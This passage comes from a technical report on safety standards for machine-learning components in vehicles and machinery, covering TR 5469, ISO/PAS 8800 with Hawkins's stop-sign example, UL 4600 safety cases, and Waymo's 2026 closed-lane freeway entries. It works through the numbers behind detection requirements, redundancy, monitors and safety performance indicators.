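The limit is also valid only if its assumptions hold. If a wet floor halves the braking rate, a truck at 2 m/s needs 3 metres to stop instead of 2. If the floor is dry but a person is walking towards the truck at 1.6 m/s, they cover 2.4 metres in the 1.5 seconds it takes to stop, so the truck needs 4.4 metres. The designer has to choose a worst case, and someone who runs may exceed it.

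A cruder limiter could cap the speed at 1 m/s everywhere, but then the network would have little left to optimise. TR 5469 warns that simple limits can make a learned component behave just like its limiter, which defeats the purpose of using machine learning. A rule that reacted only within a metre of an obstacle would be too permissive, because a truck at 3 m/s couldn't stop in time. The limiter must permit only states from which the truck can still brake in time. Control theorists call such a set of states invariant, and they use barrier functions to find one for more complicated machines. The resulting limits are typically conservative.

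### When nobody can write the limit down

Now suppose the truck has only cameras. The limiter still needs the distance to the nearest person, but that distance now comes from a network. A fixed rule can reject a negative distance, or one that jumps by ten metres between two frames, but it can't determine whether a plausible distance is correct. Checking this would require an independent way of finding people in an image, and the developers used a network because they couldn't specify such a method. The robot in Annex B has this problem because its network is part of the stopping function.

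According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, a technical supervisor is sometimes not feasible, for example for highly complex decisions. Designers can sometimes supervise something easier to measure instead. A truck with a laser scanner, for instance, can stop for any solid object, whether or not it is a person. This works in a warehouse, where an unnecessary stop mostly wastes time, but a car that braked hard on a motorway for every drifting plastic bag would create a new hazard.

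A human supervisor has different weaknesses and may override a protection that is working. TR 5469 gives the example of a driver who doesn't notice black ice, can't understand why the automated car is going so slowly, and takes over.

### Fallbacks and redundancy

Another architecture uses a monitor to detect when the AI may be failing and then switches to a simpler backup, such as a conventional controller or a power shutoff. The monitor can check the network's inputs, outputs or internal activity. The backup can be much less capable than the AI, as long as it is safe and the switch happens early enough.

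Detection is the difficult part. A monitor might look for inputs unlike the training data, but simple boundaries are unlikely to reveal gaps in data as complex as images. A network's own confidence is also unreliable, because classifiers often give wrong answers with high confidence. Developers can train a second network as the monitor, but must then show that it is sufficiently independent of the first.

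Redundancy depends on independence too. Suppose three networks each miss one person in 1,000, and the truck follows the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two networks miss the same person about three times in a million. But if all three share a tenth of their misses, perhaps because none of the training sets included wheelchairs, the majority misses about one person in 10,000, more than 30 times as many. Adding more networks with the same gap wouldn't reduce these shared misses.

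TR 5469 therefore recommends diversity in teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. This should help, but it is hard to tell how much, because there is no single accepted measure of diversity. TR 5469 also reports that images designed to fool one network often fool networks with other architectures. I therefore regard three agreeing networks as weaker evidence than one conventional limiter whose assumptions an engineer can check, where such a limiter is possible.

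### From guidance to requirements

ISO and IEC are developing the guidance in TR 5469 into a Technical Specification, TS 22440. Its first part is to contain requirements, the second guidance and the third examples. According to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, a joint working group of the ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety is writing the series. It covers the same three situations as TR 5469: AI inside a safety function, a conventional safety function that guards an AI system, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. The third situation now explicitly includes verifying safety functions, so it would cover a manufacturer that used AI to check its braking software as well as to design it.

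ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* was a single document until 6 May 2024, when the committee ended that project and registered three parts. The vote on a committee draft of part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC, so that part was still some way from publication. The progress of parts 1 and 2 is less clear. Part 1 matters most because it will determine what a manufacturer has to do.

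The next edition of IEC 61508 is further along. According to IEC's catalogue entry, voting on the final text of the software part closed on 13 November 2026, but the entry still listed the edition as in development. The 2010 edition remains current until IEC publishes the new one. The new software part adds requirements on developers' tools and on regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't broken something that used to work. The 2025 draft also has an annex on "data driven systems", but its headings concern configurable parameters, so it probably offers little guidance on machine learning.

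The more important change for AI is in part 1, where IEC's 2025 draft adopts the three technology classes. The standard would apply on its own to Class I software and together with TS 22440 to Class II software. It would not cover Class III software, although manufacturers could still apply integrity levels to the hardware that runs it. A chip could therefore carry a SIL 3 rating even though the standard doesn't cover the neural network running on it.

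If the final text keeps this arrangement, the new edition may refer manufacturers to requirements that ISO and IEC haven't yet published. The usual 36-month project period, counted from the registration of the three parts, ends in May 2027.

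## How can a maker show that a learned component is safe in the conditions it will meet?

A car can cause a crash even when no part has failed and its software runs as written. In one example in ISO 21448, a car's automatic emergency braking mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway. ISO 26262 covers only malfunctions, so this case falls under ISO 21448. ISO/PAS 8800 extends the approach to components that learn from data.

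### Harm without a fault

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (ISO, 2022). A functional insufficiency, such as an uncommon road sign missing from the specification or a camera with too short a range, causes no harm until a triggering condition activates it. In the braking example, the insufficiency is inaccurate perception, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign resemble a vehicle, perhaps its size or a bend in the road. The developer can improve the perception or restrict the function to roads where the condition doesn't arise.

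Drivers can also create triggering conditions. For example, the car may ignore stop signs if someone switches on a motorway function in town. If a driver falls asleep while supervising the car, nobody is left to correct its errors, even though the driver didn't cause them. ISO 21448 covers both kinds of misuse if the maker can reasonably foresee them, but it doesn't cover hacking or deliberate abuse.

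The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers deal with known hazardous scenarios by changing the design or restricting the system's use, then testing the result. They have to search for the unknown hazardous scenarios, and each one they find becomes a known scenario they can work on. Harmless scenarios need no action, but developers can't tell in advance which of the unknown scenarios are harmless.

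*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) shows how to quantify this search under the standard, using the standard's emergency braking example. The harm to avoid is a rear-end collision after the car brakes needlessly. The maker divides the distance that all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions, and requires needless braking to be at least as rare as those collisions. A safety factor can make the limit stricter. Suppose people have one rear-end collision per million kilometres and the maker chooses a factor of two. Needless braking may then happen at most once in 2 million kilometres, and by the three-over-rate rule the maker needs about 6 million kilometres of driving without any needless braking.

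This target is too strict because most needless braking doesn't end in a collision. It is also too lax, because emergency braking doesn't prevent every rear-end collision and so can't offset as many new ones as the comparison assumes. Road driving exposes the car to scenarios that nobody thought of, but a maker that sees no failure learns nothing about which hazards remain.

For more automated cars, the test distances become impractical. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed methods for reducing them and found that none could fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving, which suggests that cars needing a driver only as a fallback could do about as much test driving as today's driver-assistance systems. The draft bases this distance on current practice, and the calculation in ISO 21448 would require far more.

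### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) sets out a lifecycle under which each project builds its own assurance argument, the part of the safety case that deals with the AI. According to the introduction, the committee can't give detailed requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low, because AI has too many uses in vehicles and the technology changes too fast. The hazard analysis stays at vehicle level, under ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. The document also covers some systems outside ISO 21448, such as an engine controller that uses AI to improve performance.

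In January 2025, BSI published a worked example, *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025). It applies one pass of the lifecycle to a network that finds stop signs in camera images. Richard Hawkins is a safety researcher at the University of York and a member of the British committee that shadows the ISO subcommittee responsible for ISO/PAS 8800.

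The maker first defines the input space, which is everything the network may receive. The definition covers the roads, weather and light in the car's operating domain, as well as properties of the data such as image size and resolution. Software that runs before the network can reject images that are too dark or come from a damaged camera, and a rejection can send the car into a safe state. The network then draws a box around each sign and labels it. Further software combines these results with other information, tracks the objects and decides what the car should do.

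The safety requirements come from the vehicle. Engineers first decide how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. They then consider how many signs it will pass, how many frames the decision software needs to be sure of a sign, and how much distance the car needs to stop. Hawkins arrives at three requirements:

- The network must detect a stop sign on the car's path, in the correct location, in 95% of the frames where the sign is within 80 metres.
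- Where there is no stop sign, it must correctly report none in more than 99% of frames.
- It must place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

The sign's position matters because the sign may apply only to another road, such as a motorway exit. A false detection could make the car stop for nothing and be hit from behind. The original wording of the second requirement could also mean that the network must not report a false sign with more than 99% confidence.

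### What 95% of frames allows

Hawkins doesn't give a speed or frame rate, so these numbers are only an illustration. A car travelling at 16 metres a second, about 58 km/h, covers the 80 metres in five seconds. At 20 frames a second, its camera takes about 100 pictures of the sign.

If the 95% applies to each sign separately, the network may miss the sign in 5 of those frames. Even if it misses the first 5, the car recognises the sign a quarter of a second late, with 76 metres to go. Braking gently at 2 m/s², the car needs 64 metres to stop, so the requirement seems adequate on this reading at this speed. At 20 metres a second, the same braking takes 100 metres, which means the 80-metre figure also depends on a speed limit.

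If the 95% detection requirement is an average over all signs, a network could meet it by detecting 19 of every 20 signs in every frame and never detecting the other one. A car that passed 200 stop signs in 1,000 miles could then drive through 10 of them.

A network that misses a sign in one frame will probably miss it in the next, because consecutive frames show the same sign with the same branch in front of it or the same graffiti across it. If the errors were independent, a network with a 5% chance of missing the sign in each frame would have about a 1 in 10¹³⁰ chance of missing it 100 times in a row.

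Hawkins starts with the quantity that matters, the probability of failing to detect any single stop sign, and notes that the system architect can specify how many detections each sign needs. But the 95% requirement isn't tied to that probability. A safer requirement would limit the share of signs that the network fails to detect in enough frames, early enough for the vehicle to stop. If the vehicle analysis allowed one missed sign in 10,000 miles, and the vehicle met 200 signs per 1,000 miles, the network could fail on at most 1 sign in 2,000.

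The limit on false detections has a similar weakness. A 1% error rate at 20 frames a second means one false sign every five seconds on average, so the later software has to filter out brief errors, for example by ignoring any sign that appears in only one or two frames. That filter wouldn't catch an advertising board that looks like a stop sign all the way along the street.

Developers can't train or test a network directly against distances in metres, so Hawkins translates the three requirements into one score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. This score combines the share of real signs the network finds, the share of its detections that are correct, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. A single score makes networks easier to compare, but it lets a network make up for missed signs with fewer false alarms. The team therefore has to show that any network scoring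 0.90 also meets all three original requirements. For position, Hawkins describes the reverse check, that a box that fails the score must also fail the 1.2-metre limit. That would show that the score is no stricter than necessary, but a box could still pass the score and exceed the limit.

A second machine-learning requirement extends the 0.90 figure to four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign.

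### The data as part of the specification

The training data partly determine what the network does, so ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to write requirements for the data, trace them to the safety requirements and analyse the dataset for gaps that could violate them. Hawkins gives five examples. His dataset has about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, but the car is meant for Britain.

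| Data requirement | How the team in the example checks it |
|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | The camera differs, but its performance is comparable and the resolution identical |
| Every sign in the images is one found on UK roads | The team removes images of signs that Britain doesn't use |
| Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | The team trains the labellers and checks random samples |
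| Each type of sign has the same number of images | The team merges rare wildlife signs into one class and discards surplus speed-limit signs |
| The images include every viable combination of the listed conditions | The team finds too few images with heavy rain and adds synthetic ones |

These requirements give an assessor specific claims to dispute, but a team could meet the second requirement as written with data that represent the operating domain poorly. Removing German signs, for example, satisfies it but doesn't supply pictures of British streets, where cars drive on the left and approach signs from the other side of the road.

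The last requirement is much harder to meet than it looks. The listed conditions give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. If the 43 classes were equal in size, each would have about 1,200 images, fewer than one per combination. Some combinations can't occur, but the team would want more than one image of each that can. The team could cover every pair of conditions with at most 25 well-chosen combinations, but might miss problems that occur only when three conditions are present at once.

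Synthetic images fill part of the gap. The team uses a mathematical model to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspects a random sample of the AI-generated images. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) interprets ISO/PAS 8800 as requiring synthetic edge cases to expose gaps in the data and the model. Synthetic cases are useful for finding failures but are weaker evidence that there are none, because a network can learn to cope with artificial rain and still fail in real rain.

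### Choosing and verifying the network

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to justify their choice of AI technology. Hawkins's team uses YOLO, a widely used type of object detector, and starts from a network previously used in an autonomous truck, arguing that trucks and cars encounter similar enough scenes. The team trains many candidate networks, keeps those that meet both machine-learning requirements on internal test images, and picks one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. A log records each decision and the reasons for it.

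When developers choose the best of many candidates, its test score overstates its true performance because some of its advantage is luck. The verification images must therefore be new. In the example, people outside the development team create them and include extreme conditions and combinations that trouble human drivers or earlier autonomous systems, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light. ISO/PAS 8800 requires a pass criterion for every test case, and developers must test the integrated AI system as well as each component that they can test alone.

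In the example, the team adds artificial haze to the images in increasing amounts, and the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5. The stated aim is for the network to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. But Hawkins reports no test of human drivers on the same images and doesn't convert the haze level into metres of visibility, so the result doesn't yet show that the network meets this aim.

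If the network meets its requirements only in part of the input space, the developers must report this to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Those engineers might then allow the car to drive only up to a certain density of fog. This solves the problem only if the car can measure fog reliably, so reliable measurement becomes another safety requirement.

The number of different signs matters more than the number of pictures, because a hundred frames of one sign count roughly as one sign. To show with 95% confidence that the network fails on fewer than 1 sign in 2,000, the team would need to test it on about 6,000 different signs, drawn from real driving conditions, without a failure. Deliberately difficult images help find weaknesses, but they don't represent normal driving, so a team that wants a failure rate has to weight them or collect a separate sample.

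### The argument and what happens after the sale

The assurance argument joins these steps. In the stop-sign example, its main claim is that the network meets the safety requirements in its operating domain. Supporting claims concern the translation of those requirements into machine-learning requirements, the data, the network's development and the verification results. A draft of ISO/PAS 8800 that ISO circulated in August 2024 includes a pattern for such arguments, with marked points where developers can add a reason to trust an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence. Such a reason would be useful where the argument relies on German images for a British car.

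Hawkins's example stops at verification, but ISO/PAS 8800 has a clause on operation. It covers collecting data from cars in use, evaluating new risks, and retraining, revalidating and reapproving the AI. Developers also have to re-examine the assurance argument periodically. As *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) explains, insufficiencies that appear in operation should feed back into the safety requirements.

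When a car brakes for a stop sign that isn't there, its log records the sudden braking, but when it misses a real sign, the log usually looks the same as for an ordinary stretch of road. To find missed signs, the maker needs another source of information, such as a map of the signs. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor that compares a learned component's behaviour with formal rules, logs violations and uses them to improve the model or the rules. The monitor can catch only what the rules describe, so it would not detect a missed sign without a rule about mapped signs.

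### Where the numbers come from

Some engineers want to use ISO/PAS 8800 well beyond cars. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, argue that it addresses AI's risks directly instead of just patching conventional methods. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning in automated driving, but concludes that existing standards don't fully cover the limitations of neural networks.

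The main criticism, made in *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), is that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle down into error rates for each AI component. There is no established way to do this for cars that drive themselves but keep a person as a fallback. The stop-sign example supports the criticism, since Hawkins describes the steps from missed signs per 1,000 miles to 95% of frames but gives no calculation. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* finds a related gap later in the process, where makers know what they must achieve but not how to verify and quantify it.

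The method is easier to apply when the component's task is narrow. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 are enough here because the system has no complex sensors and so doesn't need ISO 21448. Engineers can also check the estimate against a measured charge. A camera system is harder to check because no instrument measures everything the camera should have detected on a street.

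ISO is now turning the document into a series of full International Standards and registered the first two parts on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will cover definitions, and ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements for any AI technology, leaving the details of machine learning to later parts. The usual 36 months would put approval in late 2029. Two separate projects, DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026) and DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* (2026), began in June 2026 and deal with the gaps critics have identified. ISO plans to publish both as Technical Reports, so they may help a maker choose a target but can't require one.

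### When there is no sign detector

Hawkins's requirements apply to a component that reports stop signs, whereas an end-to-end design uses one learned model to turn camera images into the car's path or controls. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes this approach as displacing the older chain of separate modules. Engineers have fewer connections to maintain, but *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that the source of an error is often difficult to find. If the car drives through a stop sign, the model may have failed to detect the sign, detected it but treated it as irrelevant, or planned the wrong response.

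ISO/PAS 8800 isn't limited to particular AI methods, so a maker could require the whole model to make the car stop at stop signs. It could then use STPA, a hazard analysis that starts from unsafe actions, such as failing to brake, and works back to their causes. ISO/PAS 8800 includes an example of STPA, and *UniSTPA* (2025) adapts the method to end-to-end driving. Developers can test a sign detector on stored pictures, but testing whether the car stops takes a real or simulated drive, because the car's own movements change what its camera sees next. Instead of showing a detector the 6,000 signs, they would have to run 6,000 approaches to a junction. Even a correct stop may not show that the model responded to the sign, because the car may have stopped only because the one in front did.

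Some newer systems are vision-language-action models, which combine perception, reasoning in language and action in one model (*Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, 2026). In *When and How Severely* (2026), NVIDIA researchers Priyadershi and Frtunikj applied ISO 21448 to one such model, NVIDIA's 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo R1. They ran 15,968 combinations of driving clips and disturbances to the sensor input, and measured how far the planned path deviated.

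With a 15% limit on that error, the model was acceptable on average up to a disturbance strength of 50. In some kinds of scenario, it was still acceptable at 70, the strongest disturbance in the main range, so the average was too cautious for them. The average was also a poor measure of severity, because two disturbances with the same average error could produce different shares of serious failures. Priyadershi and Frtunikj conclude that a maker should specify limits by scenario and by severity. Their results cover errors in planned paths and can't show how often the car would crash, but they are a measured example of the averaging problem in the stop-sign requirement.

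*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) judges the existing solutions under both ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 incomplete for language models. It finds that ISO/PAS 8800 has only a few short sections on value alignment, meaning whether a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. One suggested remedy is further training on human feedback, but a carmaker that buys its model from another company may be unable to carry out or inspect that training. Delay is also a problem, since a correct answer is useless if it arrives after the car has passed the junction.

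*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that most public evidence for end-to-end systems consists of benchmark results, and that formal verification is much less developed. According to the paper, practical systems will likely need a separate mechanism that monitors or limits the learned planner while the car is driving. For stop signs, this could be an independent detector or a map that makes the car brake when the planner doesn't. But a map can be out of date, and a detector would be another perception component for the maker to verify, with a limit on the share of signs it misses.

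## What does UL 4600 require of a vehicle that no person supervises?

ISO/PAS 8800 deals with the parts of a vehicle that learn from data, while UL 4600 covers everything the vehicle's safety depends on when nobody is driving or watching it, including maps, maintenance and roads. According to UL (2023), this can even include a route planner in the cloud.

UL 4600's requirements apply to the safety case, and the developer chooses the sensors, computers and driving software. "We're standardizing the safety case," said Koopman, the standard's lead technical contributor, in Mobility Engineering Tech's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*.

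### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is true or false, such as "the car avoids pedestrians". Evidence supports the claim with test results, simulations or maintenance records, for example, and the argument explains why that evidence is enough.

Most claims are too broad to test directly, so developers split them into narrower ones. ULSE's *Discussing Autonomous Trucking Standards with International Stakeholders* (2023) gives an example from a webinar with Koopman, in which the car manoeuvres around pedestrians it has detected and stops if it can't go around them. Writing the argument out shows that neither action helps a pedestrian the car hasn't detected, so the developer needs another claim about detection, with its own evidence.

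The core of UL 4600 is a set of numbered clauses in chapters 5 to 17. Each clause is a requirement, followed by prompt elements, which are topics for the safety case to address. For example, one clause requires developers to reduce the risks of software updates, and a prompt below it requires them to consider whether an update also changes what they should measure (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024, *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*).

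The prompts have four grades. Broadly, a developer can't omit a mandatory prompt, may omit a required one only if it doesn't fit the vehicle, must justify omitting a highly recommended one, and may ignore a recommended one. Other prompts describe pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. Some topics are very specific, such as lightning striking a moving vehicle or black tyre marks on a freshly paved black road.

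UL 4600 requires some specific documents, including a hazard log, which is a running list of the hazards the developer has identified. But it allows any reasonable method of finding those hazards and doesn't prescribe an order of work. The safety case must cover the vehicle's whole life, from collecting training data through testing, maintenance and updates to retirement. It must also cover changes in the vehicle's surroundings, such as new types of object on the road.

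### What the standard leaves out

UL 4600 sets no pass mark, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum test distance. Its scope excludes the question of how much risk society should accept, along with ethical questions such as how to compare the severity of different losses.

The standard also contains little on information security. It requires developers to have a security plan and to address some problems specific to self-driving vehicles, but they have to find the details elsewhere. Its scope includes physical attacks, such as someone damaging a sensor.

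Another large omission in UL 4600 concerns human supervision. Suppose a car is designed to give its driver ten seconds' warning before it hands over control. The developer has to show that the car gives the full ten seconds and that the brake pedal then works. The standard doesn't cover whether ten seconds is long enough for someone who has been reading a book.

The same limit applies to people who drive or supervise a car remotely. The developer has to show that the car sends data and responds to commands properly, but the standard has no criteria for whether the remote operator can keep the car safe. A robotaxi company that relies on remote staff for safety therefore needs other evidence for that part of its safety case. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case.

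### Keeping a vehicle inside its operating domain

A developer can exclude difficult conditions from the vehicle's operating domain, but it then has to argue that the exclusion doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk.

One of UL's examples is snow. Forecasts can be wrong, so a car that isn't meant to drive in snow may be halfway through a trip when snow starts to fall. The developer has to argue that the car can end the trip by stopping in its lane despite the snow. The developer also needs evidence that unexpected snow is rare enough in that area for the risk of these stops to be acceptable. A developer that excludes unpaved roads without lane markings has to argue that its maps will keep the car off them. This argument also has to cover how the developer will quickly identify roads that have temporarily lost their markings during repaving.

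UL 4600 requires the car or its supporting systems to detect when conditions have moved outside its defined operating domain. This is probably one of the standard's most useful requirements, because defining the domain in a document doesn't keep a car inside it.

The safety case has to cover disorderly places unless the developer excludes them. UL's examples include a farm field used for overflow parking, with cows and hay bales in it, and a fire scene where injured people are calling robotaxis to take them for treatment.

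### Who checks the safety case

UL 4600 calls for two reviews. In the self-assessment, experts from the development team examine the technical substance. An independent assessor then mainly checks whether the safety case is complete and whether each claim can be traced to its evidence, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. The most detailed technical judgments therefore come from people who helped build the vehicle. The assessor can spot a claim without evidence more easily than an unrealistic simulation.

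Mobility Engineering Tech reports that Koopman encourages companies to hire an outside firm for the assessment instead of using an employee. The assessor's report states how far the developer has met the requirements, but it doesn't include the contents of the safety case. The developer doesn't have to publish the report and receives no special certificate for conforming.

Keeping the safety case private makes it easier for a company to record weaknesses frankly, but passengers, road crews and rival engineers can't check the argument. A company's statement that it follows UL 4600 is therefore much weaker evidence than a published safety case would be.

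### Editions, users and ISO/TS 5083

Work on UL 4600 began after a talk at a UL event in April 2018, a month after a self-driving Uber prototype struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The first edition came out on 1 April 2020 and the second in March 2022. The third, from March 2023, added trucks, according to ULSE's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). The third edition also covers vehicles that travel as a team and includes new material on what happens after a crash, such as how emergency crews can safely handle the vehicle. Koopman had expected an update every year or two, but in June 2026 ANSI's online store still listed the third edition as the most recent.

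Companies don't have to announce that they use the standard, so it is hard to determine how many do. According to ULSE, Gatik, whose driverless trucks deliver goods for companies such as Walmart and Kroger, calls UL 4600 the foundation of its safety case framework. ULSE also promotes the standard as a way to meet a proposed federal law on driverless trucks. Uber's self-driving division published its own safety case framework in July 2019, before the first edition of UL 4600 appeared. Its head of safety, Nat Beuse, sat on the standard's voting panel and valued the standard as a way to structure an argument, but told Mobility Engineering Tech that nobody could simply design a vehicle to it. In June 2023, ULSE reported that China was adopting UL 4600 as a national standard and that a Japanese research institute was studying it.

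ISO/TS 5083, a Technical Specification on automated driving, covers many of the same topics as UL 4600 but concentrates on designing and testing the vehicle. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan, 2026) describes the specification as offering system-level design principles, risk criteria and validation metrics. The specification also calls for a safety case for a specific driving feature in a specific environment, and it includes cybersecurity.

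Mudunuri and colleagues recommend using the two documents together. A developer could use ISO/TS 5083 to plan its design and tests, then use UL 4600 to look for gaps in the safety argument based on the results.

### A small safety case for closed roads

Suppose a robotaxi company wants to claim that its cars don't enter closed freeway lanes. No amount of evidence could show that this never happens, so the company needs to set a limit on how often it does. In this invented example, the limit is one entry for every 10,000 times a car approaches a closure. The company supports the claim with four narrower claims.

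| Claim | Evidence | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The map shows at least 95% of closures before a car reaches them, and the route planner avoids all of those | Comparison of the maps and routes with road crews' records | A crew starts early or closes a different lane |
| The car fails to recognise fewer than 1 closure in 1,000 | Tests on 3,000 different closures that were not in the training data, with no failures | Closures missing from the map are harder to recognise than those in the tests |
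| The car stays out of any closure it recognises | Simulations in which another hazard makes the closed lane look attractive | The planner gives the other hazard priority |
| A car that enters anyway slows down and then stops or leaves safely | Trials on a test track laid out like a work zone | The car stops in the path of a works vehicle |

The map misses 1 closure in 20, and the car fails to recognise 1 in 1,000. If these errors are independent, both happen in 1 encounter in 20,000, which is within the limit of 1 in 10,000. But the closures missing from the map may be the hastily arranged ones, with fewer cones and no advance signs. If the car fails to recognise 1 in 50 of those, it enters a closure once in 1,000 encounters, ten times the limit. Both original figures could still be correct, but multiplying them would be wrong because the errors would not be independent.

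UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators to catch such errors once the vehicles are in service. Each indicator is tied to a particular claim and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the developer has to treat the claim as false. Ratiu and colleagues point out that a claim can also be false when the measurement hasn't crossed the threshold.

Suppose the fleet has 1,000 encounters a week, so the limit allows an average of 0.1 entries a week. The company could set its threshold at two entries in one calendar week. If the cars were exactly at the limit and entries were independent, the probability of crossing the threshold in a given week would be

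1 − e^(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.0047

That is about one false alarm in four years, so an alarm would be strong evidence against the claim. But if the true rate were one entry a week, the alarm would come after about four weeks on average, and about four cars would have driven into closures by then.

An indicator like this is called lagging because it counts events that have already happened. UL 4600 also requires leading indicators, which give warning before anyone gets hurt. The company could track the share of closures missing from the map, with a threshold of 5%, or the share that cars recognise only within the last 100 metres. A car can't count the closures it never recognised, so these figures have to come partly from road crews' records.

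Ratiu and colleagues, most of whom work for Volkswagen companies, also suggest monitoring the indicators themselves. If cars enter closures while every leading indicator stays within its threshold, the company is measuring the wrong things. Their proposal is an early design, and they report no results from a fleet.

### Waymo and the freeway closures of 2026

Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes at least 24 times between April and November 2026. These events show where an argument like the one in the invented safety case can fail, though that case isn't Waymo's.

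*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, describes 13 of the entries. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones that road crews had planned in advance. In the example's terms, the map and the car's recognition apparently failed on the same closures, so multiplying their error rates would have been misleading.

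Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken measures to improve its cars' awareness of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. According to the report, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. However good the cameras are, the second cause would defeat the claim that a car stays out of any closure it recognises.

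The company restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall. It began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways from 25 June. The new software was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone.

Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more entries between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo updated its software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Three days later, three cars entered lanes that crews had closed with cones.

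California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the department acted because three Waymo cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame and another apparently tried to get past highway patrol officers who were slowing traffic. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates the Burlingame entries to 5 November, but they may be the same three that the recall notice dates to 9 November.

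Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them. On 19 November it filed a recall covering 4,488 vehicles, and it was still working on a remedy at the end of the month.

The example's threshold of two entries in a calendar week would have raised an alarm in April, in May and on 9 November. It would also have raised at least one between 1 October and 6 November, because with eight entries in six calendar weeks, at least two must fall in the same week. Waymo's number of encounters isn't public, so the right threshold for its fleet might be different. Several cars entered on the same day, so the entries weren't independent, and the figure of one false alarm in four years is too optimistic. Even so, seven entries in a day suggest a fault that the whole fleet shares.

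Waymo already knew about the entries, so an alarm alone wouldn't have solved the problem. Its safety committee met the day after the five entries in April and the day after the seven in May. It then did what Ratiu and colleagues recommend when an indicator crosses its threshold, which can include restricting where the vehicles drive.

Waymo returned to freeways in June, nine days after the update began, but the recall report contains no test results to justify the return. At 1,000 encounters a week, it would take about 30 weeks, or 30,000 encounters without an entry, to show with 95% confidence that the updated cars met the example's limit. Simulations and test drives with a specialist behind the wheel could have provided evidence much faster. Under UL 4600, a developer would have to present this evidence and explain why the simulated closures resembled the ones the cars had entered. The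 developer would still decide how much evidence was enough, and outsiders might never see it.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane entries. It described them as largely isolated and cited its overall record, which by its own figures includes 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That record is relevant to whether robotaxis do more good than harm, but it is weak evidence of safety around lane closures. Road workers are a tiny share of the people a robotaxi passes, so they could face a high risk without much effect on the average.

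There are signs of a similar problem with school buses. In November, NHTSA began examining whether a Waymo software update had failed to stop the company's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, Koopman had already counted the spring entries as the third such case.

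California now wants Waymo to show, before its cars return to the state's freeways, that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. This is close to asking for a safety case, except that the regulator judges whether the evidence is sufficient.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

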